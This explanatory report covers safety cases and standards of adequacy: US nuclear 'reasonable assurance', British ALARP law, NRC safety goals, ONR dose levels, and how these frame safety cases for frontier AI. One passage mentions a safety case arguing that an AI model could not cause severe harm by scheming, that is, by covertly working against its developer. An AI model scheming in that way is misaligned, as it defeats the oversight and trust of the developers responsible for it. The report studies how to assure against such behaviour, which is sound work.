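# Standards of adequacy and probability language in safety cases, from nuclear power to AI

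## What is a safety case, and when is it adequate?

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for accepting that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, petrochemical installations and warships write one before a major step, such as building the plant or putting the ship into service, and a regulator or senior official then decides whether to allow it. That decision needs a standard of adequacy, which is the legal or technical test that the safety case must pass. Some of these tests are numerical, but many are phrases, such as "reasonable assurance" or "as low as reasonably practicable", and the reader has to find out what would satisfy them. Governments and companies that want safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face the same problem.

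### The parts of a safety case

AI researchers borrowed their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-056 defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a stated application and environment. The safety case report is a separate document that summarises the argument and evidence, according to the ministry's guidance for its own project teams, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). The safety case itself keeps changing. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, 2024) describes how it starts as an argument that engineers could make a capability safe, and later has to show that they did so and that the crew maintains and operates it safely.

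The top-level claim is the statement about safety that the whole safety case is meant to support. In naval work, this is typically that the system is acceptably safe for its context of use. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence to settle it. One pattern that Inge and colleagues adapt from military aviation has four branches: the design is safe, someone has identified the hazards and manages them, the users can operate and maintain the equipment safely, and a management system keeps practice safe. A type-approval certificate might support the first branch, and incident reports might support the last. The ministry accepts very different kinds of evidence, including test results, operating history, analysis and expert judgement.

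Every safety case also depends on assumptions, which set the conditions under which its argument holds. For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for an AI model. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

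A safety case includes an argument, which a folder of test results lacks. According to Buhl and colleagues, the case must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and its conclusion must concern an outcome (the system is safe enough), not merely the developer's conduct (the system went through the best available tests). A written argument can still be a bad one. Inge and colleagues, two of whom work in the ministry's procurement organisation, complain of long reports on minor equipment, consultants who write them with little access to the design, and a tendency to assume that the top-level claim is true and collect support for it.

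British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other hazardous industries followed. The idea reached frontier AI mainly through two 2024 papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which both cited its record in those industries. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adopted the Ministry of Defence definition and began a research programme, but conceded that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models far more advanced than those of the day. Developers have adopted the term too, as in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* of September 2026. Some safety engineers have reservations. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the AI work justifies a finished model at the point of release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly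 because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, with testing as only one step among many.

### What a standard of adequacy has to settle

To judge whether a safety case is adequate, a decision-maker needs to know how much risk the operator may impose, how confident one must be that the actual risk is within that limit, and who is responsible for showing that it is.

The acceptable level of risk can be expressed as a number or in words. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues use a number, calling a risk unacceptable if the AI system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. British safety law mostly uses words, requiring the operator to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

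A rule about how much risk is acceptable doesn't specify how strong the proof must be. In the US, nuclear regulators must have "reasonable assurance" before licensing, a standard expressed in words. A British study of computers in the nuclear industry proposed a counterpart to ALARP, the principle that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Operators would also have to be as confident as reasonably practicable that their claims about risk were true. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007), two of whose authors had taken part in the study, reported that nobody had yet adopted the proposed principle.

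The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because if the regulator had to prove danger, a lack of data would let the activity proceed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation places the burden on the operator. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that a condition of the standard site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Buhl and colleagues make the same rule part of the safety case method, treating a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

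A safety case can give a precise figure and still leave much of this unsettled. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write the software for robots that work beside people. Its top-level claim has a target of 1 in 10,000 over three months. They present the draft as immature, and they note in their list of open objections that it contains no derivation of that number and no assessment of confidence in it. The omission is easy to make because a figure such as 1 in 10,000 looks like a complete answer.

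### Risk and confidence in one sentence

The operator of a chemical plant might write, "We are 95% confident that the accident frequency is below 1 in 10,000 a year." The 1 in 10,000 a year is an upper limit on the risk estimate, which is the stated probability or frequency of a defined harm. The 95% is the operator's confidence, or degree of belief that the claim about risk is true. It does not mean that the plant has a 95% chance of avoiding an accident.

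Bloomfield and colleagues trace the two numbers to two sources of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about the world, because nobody knows when the circumstances that make a system fail will next combine. The second is uncertainty about the assessment, since the data may be incomplete, the model wrong or an assumption false. One number can therefore change without the other. If the operator fits a better relief valve, the accident frequency falls. If the operator spends a year testing the existing valve and finds no fault, the plant is no safer, but confidence in the claim rises.

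The frequency and the confidence level have to be stated together because the same evidence supports many pairs of them. If plants of this design have run for 30,000 plant-years without an accident, and accidents arrive at random at a constant rate, that record alone supports 95% confidence in a frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year. It equally supports 99% confidence in a frequency below about 1 in 6,500, or 50% confidence in one below about 1 in 43,000. An operator allowed to leave out the confidence level could quote the last figure and appear about four times safer than at 95% confidence.

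Could a regulator merge the two into a single probability of an accident? Bloomfield and colleagues show what this takes, for a safety system that has to respond to a demand. Call the claimed ceiling *y* and the doubt about it *x*. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the true failure probability sits exactly at *y* if the claim is right, and failure is certain if the claim is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

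(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For a year at the chemical plant, with *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.0001, the formula gives 0.0501, or about 1 in 20. Almost all of that comes from the 5% doubt. If the operator had claimed a frequency below one in a billion with the same 95% confidence, the worst case would still be about 1 in 20. Confidence also doesn't make up for a high frequency. Few regulators would be satisfied by complete certainty that accidents happen less than once in ten years.

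The worst case is pessimistic, since being wrong about a plant seldom means certain disaster within the year. If the operator could show that the true frequency was at most a hundred times the claimed ceiling, the overall figure would drop to about 6 in 10,000, still six times that ceiling. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for such limits but consider them harder to defend.

Their work with more realistic curves supports the same conclusion. They start from an assessor who thinks the most likely failure probability of a system is 0.003 per demand. When the assessor has little doubt, the average over the values the assessor considers possible is 0.004. When the assessor has a lot of doubt, the average rises to 0.01, because the true value can be much further above a small number than below it. They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three doubted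 it strongly. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, yet the average over the values they considered possible was 0.01. With so few experts and a single system, this is only an illustration, but it shows that doubt of about 10% can raise the average to the limit claimed.

### Why a risk needs an event, an exposure and a period

"A risk of 1 in 10,000" has no definite meaning until the writer says what might happen, to what or from what source, and over what period. The table below restates the chemical plant's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that the plant runs continuously, the rate stays constant, and plants fail independently.

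| Exposure and period | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| One plant, one hour | about 1 in 88 million |
| One plant, one year | 1 in 10,000 |
| One plant, a lifetime of 40 years | about 1 in 250 |
| 100 plants, one year | about 1 in 100 |
| 100 plants, 40 years | about 1 in 3 |

All five rows describe the same plant design. A company that wants to reassure people will tend to quote the hourly figure, while an opponent will tend to quote the figure for the whole fleet over its lifetime.

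Comparisons across industries go wrong for the same reason. Aviation engineers work with failure rates of one in a billion per hour. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a billion hours is around 115,000 years. For a system that never stops, the aviation figure is therefore about eleven times stricter than 1 in 10,000 a year, though it looks 100,000 times stricter if you ignore the difference between hours and years. Hours of use also matter, because a machine that runs for 2,000 hours a year with the same annual risk as the plant is more than four times as risky per hour of operation.

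Some systems have no natural hourly failure rate because they act only when something else goes wrong. For an emergency shutdown system, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand. If the system fails once in 1,000 demands and the plant needs it once every ten years, it will fail to stop an emergency once every 10,000 years on average. If the plant needs it every month, it will fail about once every 80 years.

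The strictness of the target in the robotics company's trial safety case also depends on the period it covers. A risk of 1 in 10,000 over three months would add up to about 4 in 10,000 over a year if the company renewed the claim at the same level each quarter. The event has to be defined just as carefully. Barrett and colleagues had started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, or covertly working against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and an earlier review took it to mean damage above $1 billion. Many customers would find a far smaller loss unacceptable, so the draft for the robotics company uses a quantified threshold instead.

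### Standards, limits, targets and processes

The legal force of a number in a safety rule can depend on whether it is a limit or a target. A risk limit is a number that a risk estimate may not exceed. A risk target is a goal, and missing it does not by itself make the activity unlawful.

British radiation rules contain both legal limits and targets, expressed as doses in millisieverts rather than accident probabilities. For people outside a nuclear site, ONR sets out a legal limit of 1 millisievert a year from sources on the site and a lower objective of 0.02. An operator whose neighbours receive 0.5 millisieverts a year is within the limit but far above the objective, and must still reduce the dose as far as is reasonably practicable. For the average dose to groups of employees who work with radiation, the two figures are 10 and 0.5 millisieverts, and both are targets. The regulator used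 to call the upper figure in such pairs a "Basic Safety Limit" but later renamed it a "Basic Safety Level". Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* reports that the regulator now calls every numerical criterion a target unless the law makes it a limit.

The legal standard behind such numbers is the test in the law itself, which need not contain a number. ONR separates goal-based duties, which usually depend on what is reasonable and let the operator choose the means, from prescriptive duties, which may specify a number, the means of compliance, or both. An operator can therefore meet every dose limit and still breach the general duty if it failed to make a cheap and obvious improvement.

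Rules that prescribe a process specify what the operator must do, such as run a certain test or consult a named party, but not how low the resulting risk must be. The Ministry of Defence moved away from this approach in January 2005. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the revised Defence Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can check compliance with specific rules more consistently, and that the subjective review of a safety case will sometimes let a poor one through. They still prefer safety cases in fields where experts have little confidence that any particular set of precautions will reduce the risk enough, and they think frontier AI is probably such a field.

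A safety case can still include evidence that an operator followed a process, but Bloomfield and colleagues would give it little weight. If the argument for a system rests mainly on process compliance and expert judgement, they suggest weakening the claim by two standard reliability levels, which makes the claimed failure probability a hundred times higher. They base the size of this adjustment on their modelling of doubt, not on a count of real failures.

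## What do "reasonable assurance" and "high assurance" mean in US nuclear law?

The standard of adequacy in US nuclear law is "reasonable assurance" of "adequate protection". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to find, before a reactor may operate, that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The regulator has consistently read this as requiring "reasonable assurance" that the protection is in place. Reasonable assurance is therefore how sure the regulator must be that the public bears no more risk than adequate protection allows. The regulator also speaks of operation without "undue risk", by which it means the same thing as adequate protection.

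The Act does not define adequate protection. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to give the term a practical meaning, a task the NRC later took over. In 1956 the AEC told Congress that designers and operators had to reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". Nobody could calculate that probability at the time, so engineers imagined certain severe accidents and used pessimistic assumptions to set an upper bound on the harm. There was no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until the NRC's Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. By then regulators had been granting permits for almost twenty years, and the courts had begun to say what the standard required.

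### How sure the regulator must be

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) arose from the first contested licensing decision under the Act. A company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, then a fairly new type, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. In August 1956 the AEC gave it a provisional construction permit, although the AEC's safety advisers had been "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run. Three labour unions objected, but after long hearings the AEC found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk and let the permit stand. An appeals court overruled the AEC, holding that it had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation.

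The Supreme Court disagreed. It said the AEC could accept less certainty before construction than before operation, when it would have to make a positive finding that the public had adequate protection and could not rely on an absence of evidence of danger. The AEC had warned the company that the degree of reasonable assurance that satisfied it for a construction permit "would not be the same" as for an operating licence. The Court found this sensible because reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve apparently insuperable problems while they built the plant. It also deferred to the AEC's reading of its own rule, noting that a congressional committee had heard about the practice many times and had never suggested changing it.

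"Reasonable assurance" therefore covered at least two levels of certainty from the start, and the Court did not express either as a probability. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, feared that the stricter level would never really apply. He argued that once a company had spent millions, momentum would be on its side, and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". The majority answered that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence, a point that both the government and the company had conceded. That settled the law, but the investment could still influence the agency in practice. To contain that pressure, the majority had to rely on further hearings, a public report from the AEC's safety advisers and later review by the courts.

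Some fifteen years later, in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), a citizens' group argued that reasonable assurance required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A utility had begun building a nuclear plant at North Anna, Virginia, when excavation exposed a geological fault under the site. The group wanted that level of proof that the fault was not "capable", the NRC's term for a fault with certain signs of recent movement or earthquakes, or a link to another fault that has them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument. It reasoned that the NRC would have written such a demanding test into its rules if it had wanted one, and that the phrase "without undue risk" allows some risk. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in an earlier case (1975) quotes the NRC's statement that "we cannot — and do not — claim 'assurance'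 as an absolute".

The judges in *North Anna* did not say which lesser standard applied. The NRC's licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", meaning that one side's evidence is clearly stronger. An NRC appeal board saw no need to choose a standard because the evidence was good enough under any of them, and the court agreed. An undisturbed layer of saprolite, a soft rock formed by weathering, lay across the fault. Even the most cautious dating made the layer more than 500,000 years old, so the fault could not have moved in that time. Two other dating methods also pointed to a very old fault. The court thought this evidence met even the citizens' group's standard. The case therefore offers little guidance on how weak evidence can be and still provide reasonable assurance.

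Even if the licensing board was right, its test would not let the NRC license a reactor that is merely more likely than not to be safe. The board applied the test to one factual question, whether the fault was capable, and the NRC's detailed rules determined what followed from the answer. Under those rules, a fault is capable if, for example, it has moved at or near the surface within the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly within the past 500,000. Nobody in the case converted such figures into an annual probability, but it can be done roughly. If fault movements came at random and at a constant rate, 500,000 years without one would support 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 170,000 a year. Real faults are less regular, and a movement would not necessarily cause a reactor accident, but the calculation gives an idea of how strong the evidence was.

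The court also accepted a description in words rather than a number, "vanishingly small", for the risk that the plant's new cooling lake, Lake Anna, might reactivate the fault. Investigators had found twelve documented cases worldwide in which a reservoir set off earthquakes, against 28,000 reservoirs in the United States alone. In those twelve cases the earthquakes began within a year of filling, and Lake Anna had already gone three years without incident. The NRC still made the utility install instruments to detect small earthquakes, so in finding reasonable assurance it allowed for the possibility that it was wrong.

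### Where cost may count

A third line of cases concerned cost. The NRC sometimes orders changes, called backfits, to plants it has already licensed. In 1985 it adopted a rule that it would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased protection and the benefit justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding on backfits.

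In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit took a middle position, finding two tiers in the Act. The NRC must determine what adequate protection requires, and impose it, without regard to cost. Adequate protection is "not absolute protection", so further improvements will always be possible, and the NRC may weigh their costs against their benefits as strictly as it likes. In British law, by contrast, the ALARP principle makes cost part of the basic duty to reduce risk.

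Suppose NRC engineers want an existing plant to add a backup generator for $20 million. If the plant needs the generator to provide adequate protection, the owner has to pay, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere. If the plant already provides adequate protection, the NRC has to show that the generator adds substantial protection and is worth $20 million. Whether the owner has to add the generator can therefore depend entirely on where the NRC draws the line between adequate and additional protection.

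The 1985 rule failed on this point. It exempted from the cost test changes needed to avoid undue risk, but the NRC explained in an accompanying statement that the exemption did not cover new interpretations of undue risk. The agency could therefore have let cost influence the definition of adequate protection and then enforced that definition without mentioning cost. The court threw out the whole rule. The NRC's replacement, issued in 1988, barred the agency from considering cost at all in "defining, redefining, or enforcing" adequate protection.

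The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged that rule too. It argued that a ban on considering cost meant little unless the NRC also adopted "objective criteria" for telling necessary improvements from optional ones. This was a reasonable worry, because without such criteria people outside the agency can't easily tell whether cost influenced its decisions about what was necessary. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without them in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), but left the group free to challenge particular decisions later. The courts had limited what the NRC could consider, but let it decide how much protection was adequate.

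In practice, applicants show reasonable assurance largely by complying with the NRC's detailed rules. A law journal article, *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, explains that compliance creates a presumption of reasonable assurance, which lasts until someone shows circumstances that cast doubt on it. The presumption gives applicants a definite target, but it also spreads the meaning of adequate protection across a large body of technical requirements. Jamali, a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, observes in *Adequate protection at the DOE's nuclear facilities* (2015) that the Act, the NRC and the courts have all avoided a concrete definition, leaving the NRC to decide case by case.

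### The safety goals

Regulators and their advisers had meanwhile been trying to set a numerical standard for reactor safety. In 1973 the AEC's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's outside experts, proposed the same figure but defined a serious accident differently. The staff counted any accident that exposed people to more than the doses in the siting rules, such as 25 rem (250 millisieverts) to the whole body. The committee counted only accidents that did as much harm as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The committee's version was looser because many accidents could exceed the dose limits without doing that much harm.

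The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the question urgent, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The following year the advisory committee proposed pairs of numbers, each with a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, for example, the limit was 10 and the goal was fewer than 2 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor would produce in a year of running without a break. The committee considered coal when choosing these numbers, and thought its pollution killed between 10 and 200 people for the same amount of electricity. The proposal would also have required further improvements costing up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided.

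The NRC adopted its safety goal policy in 1986. Its best-known part is the 0.1% rule, under which the risk that a nuclear plant adds for people living nearby should be less than 0.1% of the risk they face from all other sources. The rule applies separately to prompt deaths from an accident and to later deaths from cancer. So if 5 in 10,000 people near a plant die in other accidents each year, and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the goals are fewer than 5 prompt deaths per 10 million people a year and fewer than 2 cancer deaths per million.

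Calculating the risk to a neighbour is laborious, because the analyst has to trace the radioactive material out of the plant and estimate who would breathe or eat it. The NRC therefore uses two simpler figures as stand-ins. Reactor core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a plant's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. Jamali reports that, in the risk assessments done so far, plants that met both figures generally met the underlying health goals with some margin.

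The goals apply to the mean of the range of values that the analyst considers possible, according to Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper from the NRC's chief executive to its commissioners. This makes doubt count against the plant. Imagine an analyst who is 90% sure that the core damage frequency at a plant is 2 in 100,000 a year but sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is then

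0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000118,

or about 1.2 in 10,000. The plant misses the figure of 1 in 10,000, although the analyst thinks it very probably five times safer than that. However, a mean reflects only the doubts that the analyst has included. If nobody thought of a certain kind of accident, it adds nothing to the calculation. Travers's staff wanted the policy to make clear that decision-makers must also consider errors in the model and gaps in the list of accidents.

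The goals are also limited in what they measure. The cancer goal uses the average risk to people within 10 miles of the plant, so a plant with 100,000 neighbours and one with a million can have the same average risk, although the second would cause ten times as many deaths. Travers acknowledges that averaging sets no explicit limit on harm to society as a whole, but notes that the NRC counts the total radiation dose to the population when deciding whether a new requirement is worth its cost.

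### Why meeting the goals is not adequate protection

In June 1990 the NRC's commissioners told their staff that the safety goals were meant to define "how safe is safe enough", and that they saw no need for a generic definition of adequate protection. These statements are compatible because the NRC uses safety goals and adequate protection for different decisions. Travers describes three regions of risk. In the highest, the NRC requires improvements whatever they cost, because the plant lacks adequate protection. In the middle region, it requires improvements that are worth their cost. In the lowest, where risk is below the safety goals, it considers further requirements unjustified.

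The NRC therefore stops asking for more safety once a plant meets the goals, but it may not let a plant operate without adequate protection. A plant with a core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year misses the goal, but the NRC may still find that it provides adequate protection. The NRC took this view in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers the use of risk calculations when an operator wants to change the terms of its licence. Jamali quotes the guide's statement that reactors should routinely operate "only at a prudent margin above adequate protection". The guide gives the core damage and large release figures as an example of such a margin.

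A low risk estimate doesn't excuse an operator from the rules. If a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 but its emergency pumps do not comply with its licence, the operator cannot use the estimate to justify leaving them as they are. The NRC can order the repair without a cost-benefit test, because the 1988 backfit rule exempts changes that bring a plant into compliance.

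By 1999 the NRC was under pressure to be clearer about what counts as adequate protection. Travers mentions criticism in Congress that its safety decisions lacked consistency and transparency, and a draft report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that asked for a clear definition. His staff suggested a compromise, a "zone of presumptive adequate protection". A plant that met certain thresholds, which could be numerical, would pass. If a plant missed them, it would not automatically fail, but the NRC would look more closely at its risks.

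According to Jamali, the main obstacle is uncertainty in the risk assessments, which makes the NRC unwilling to rely on them alone. He adds that a few plants may not have large margins to the health goals. If Congress or the NRC made those goals legal limits, a revised calculation could put such a plant in breach even if nothing at the plant had changed. Jamali still thinks numbers can help. He proposed that the Department of Energy, which oversees its own nuclear facilities, should normally judge adequate protection by compliance with its rules, and use quantitative goals when a facility doesn't fully comply or its circumstances differ from those the rules were written for. This resembles the NRC staff's compromise, but Jamali would use the numbers mainly to help with hard cases, while the staff would have used them to identify easy ones.

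### Is "high assurance" higher?

The NRC's security rules use the stronger phrase "high assurance". A power reactor must have high assurance of protection against the design-basis threat of radiological sabotage, a specified kind of attack that the NRC bases on the methods of actual terrorist groups. The operator must show that its guards, barriers and alarms would defeat the attackers, but not that an attack is improbable. The usual accident calculations are of little help here. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan Section 13.6.1* explains that they leave out deliberate acts, such as exploding a vehicle bomb inside the building that contains the reactor, and rely on security to keep the bomb at a safe distance.

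On 5 October 2016, the commissioners said they consider "high assurance" equivalent to "reasonable assurance" for deciding how much regulation a plant needs, although "high assurance" sounds more demanding. *Options and Recommendation for Physical Security for Advanced Reactors* (Doane, 2018) reports this view, which they gave in an instruction about the inspections that test a plant's guards with mock attacks. The instruction told staff to keep the equivalence in mind when writing rules, inspecting plants and running the mock attacks, but it left the words "high assurance" in the rules.

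The disagreement over what this meant surfaced in 2017, when the NRC published draft guidance for its reviewers of security plans. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, was the only organisation to comment. It complained that the draft used "high assurance" many times without mentioning that the commissioners had declared it equivalent to reasonable assurance. The NRC staff agreed to quote the commissioners' statement but added their own explanation. They wrote that reasonable assurance is a "sliding scale" that depends on how serious the event would be, and that high assurance is one point on that scale, comparable to the assurance required against severe accidents with consequences similar to those of sabotage.

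The industry had good reason to want the equivalence stated plainly. The number of guards affects running costs throughout a plant's life, and Doane reports that developers of new reactors regard the security rules as a key factor in whether their designs make business sense. If "high" meant more than "reasonable", a reviewer could always cite the text to ask for one more guard or barrier. Objecting to the cost would not help, because the NRC is not allowed to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

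The staff's reading has advantages too. It explains why the rules use a different word, and it fits the commissioners' statement, which compares the two phrases only to set the level of regulation. It also has a precedent in the AEC's position in the Detroit case, where the required degree of reasonable assurance rose between construction and operation. But on the staff's scale, high assurance equals reasonable assurance only for the most serious events. For a minor fault, reasonable assurance would demand less. The staff attached no probabilities to the scale, so an operator cannot calculate whether its security plan meets the required level.

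The institute also wanted the guidance to give more weight to consequences. It argued that local police might be able to respond in place of on-site guards if a new reactor could not release much radioactive material even after a successful attack. The staff replied that the rules already reflected consequences. Research reactors, for instance, do not have to defend against the design-basis threat of sabotage, because the possible release is limited. The staff also said that guidance for reviewers could not create an alternative to the rules. In August 2018 Doane, then the NRC's executive director, recommended changing the rules so that advanced reactors with smaller and slower releases could meet different security requirements and rely less on armed guards. Some of her staff disagreed.

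## How does British safety law decide that a risk is low enough?

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer in Great Britain must protect its employees, and anyone else its work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty is the legal basis of the ALARP principle, and it sets no figure for an acceptable risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, reduces the principle to two questions for the operator: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't you do it? An operator may answer that a precaution would cost far too much for the good it would do.

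### Gross disproportion and the burden of proof

The test for "far too much" comes from a 1949 mining case in which a widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, or underground passageway. According to CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

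In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets the burden of proof by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. If they are roughly equal, the owner has to take the precaution. An owner who can't show how they compare also loses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same approach today, and warns nuclear operators that a court would expect them to produce evidence that they had reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

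ONR disregards whether an operator can afford a precaution, so a struggling company has to meet the same standard as a rich one. An operator also can't count costs that fall on somebody else. If two companies run neighbouring sites, the first can't refuse a safety measure on the ground that it would cost the second money.

Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. Fingleton (2025), who led a government taskforce, called the case law inconsistent in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the Prime Minister. Early judgments asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and later ones added "gross". More recently, Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called this addition "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers are divided on whether his comment binds other courts, and ONR still requires gross disproportion.

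Most employers never do the weighing, because they can follow what regulators call relevant good practice, meaning precautions that usually reduce a given risk to ALARP. Official codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' guidance, other published standards, and then an industry's unwritten practices. Employers need not follow the best practice available, and ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on it. They may also depart from good practice if the alternative meets the legal duty. But little good practice exists for a new technology, so an operator has to argue from first principles that it has done enough.

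### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has figures for how much risk people will tolerate. They stem from a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In February 1988, HSE responded by publishing the first version of its "tolerability" document, which compared nuclear risks with other risks. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry. HSE had received over 150 responses to its consultation, and it reported that nobody had identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

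HSE divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For a worker, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable. For a member of the public the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, since the public usually has less choice about the risk and gains less from it. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either, and ONR compares such risks to those of crossing the road. The limit for workers is not especially strict, since someone who spent 40 years in a job at the limit would have about a 1 in 25 chance of being killed by it. ONR explains that even people in the most dangerous occupations, such as offshore fishing, would consider a risk above that limit too high.

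Regulators use the three regions to judge how concerned to be about a risk, but the regions don't determine whether an employer has complied with the Act. Suppose a factory exposes each worker to a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, and a £50 guard on one machine would halve it. The risk is broadly acceptable, but the factory may still be breaking the law by not fitting the guard. The owner of an old nuclear building, on the other hand, may take every reasonable precaution and still expose workers to a risk of 1 in 500 a year. ONR accepts that such an owner may have met the ALARP duty, but would consider the risk unacceptable and might act to stop the work.

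Figures for individual risk also leave out how many people an accident could harm. A plant that exposes ten neighbours to a risk of 1 in a million has the same figure as one that exposes a whole city to it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, therefore has a separate measure for accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people through radiation. It puts the upper boundary at 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site and the lower one at 1 in 10 million. The operator has to include cancer deaths that might occur many years later and far from the plant.

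### The nuclear regulator's numbers

ONR turns these regions into nine pairs of numbers for nuclear sites: a risk is unacceptable above the basic safety level and broadly acceptable below the basic safety objective. Fingleton shows where the objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a site came from. Radiation experts assume that each sievert of exposure adds 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that the harm stays proportional to the dose however small the dose becomes. The dose that matches a risk of 1 in a million is therefore

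0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

The same arithmetic converts the legal dose limits into risks. The limit for workers, 20 millisieverts a year, gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, equal to HSE's upper boundary for workers. The limit for the public, 1 millisievert a year, gives a risk of 1 in 20,000, half HSE's upper boundary for the public.

ONR specifies how often accidents at a facility may expose somebody outside the site to a given dose. The table gives the figures from the 2026 draft, which calls the lower number a "regulatory focus level" instead of an objective.

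| Dose to a person off the site (millisieverts) | Basic safety level (accidents a year) | Regulatory focus level (accidents a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| over 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An accident that gives ten times the dose has to be ten times rarer. In each of the first four rows, the largest dose multiplied by the basic safety level is an average of 1 millisievert a year, which is also the legal limit for routine public exposure.

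According to Fingleton, the only basic safety levels that are legally binding are the annual dose limits of 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public. ONR says in its draft that its risk framework "has no legal status" and serves to direct inspectors' attention. ONR still expects every new plant to meet the basic safety levels. If an existing plant exceeds one, the operator may keep running it only if there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce it as soon as it can. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the plant down.

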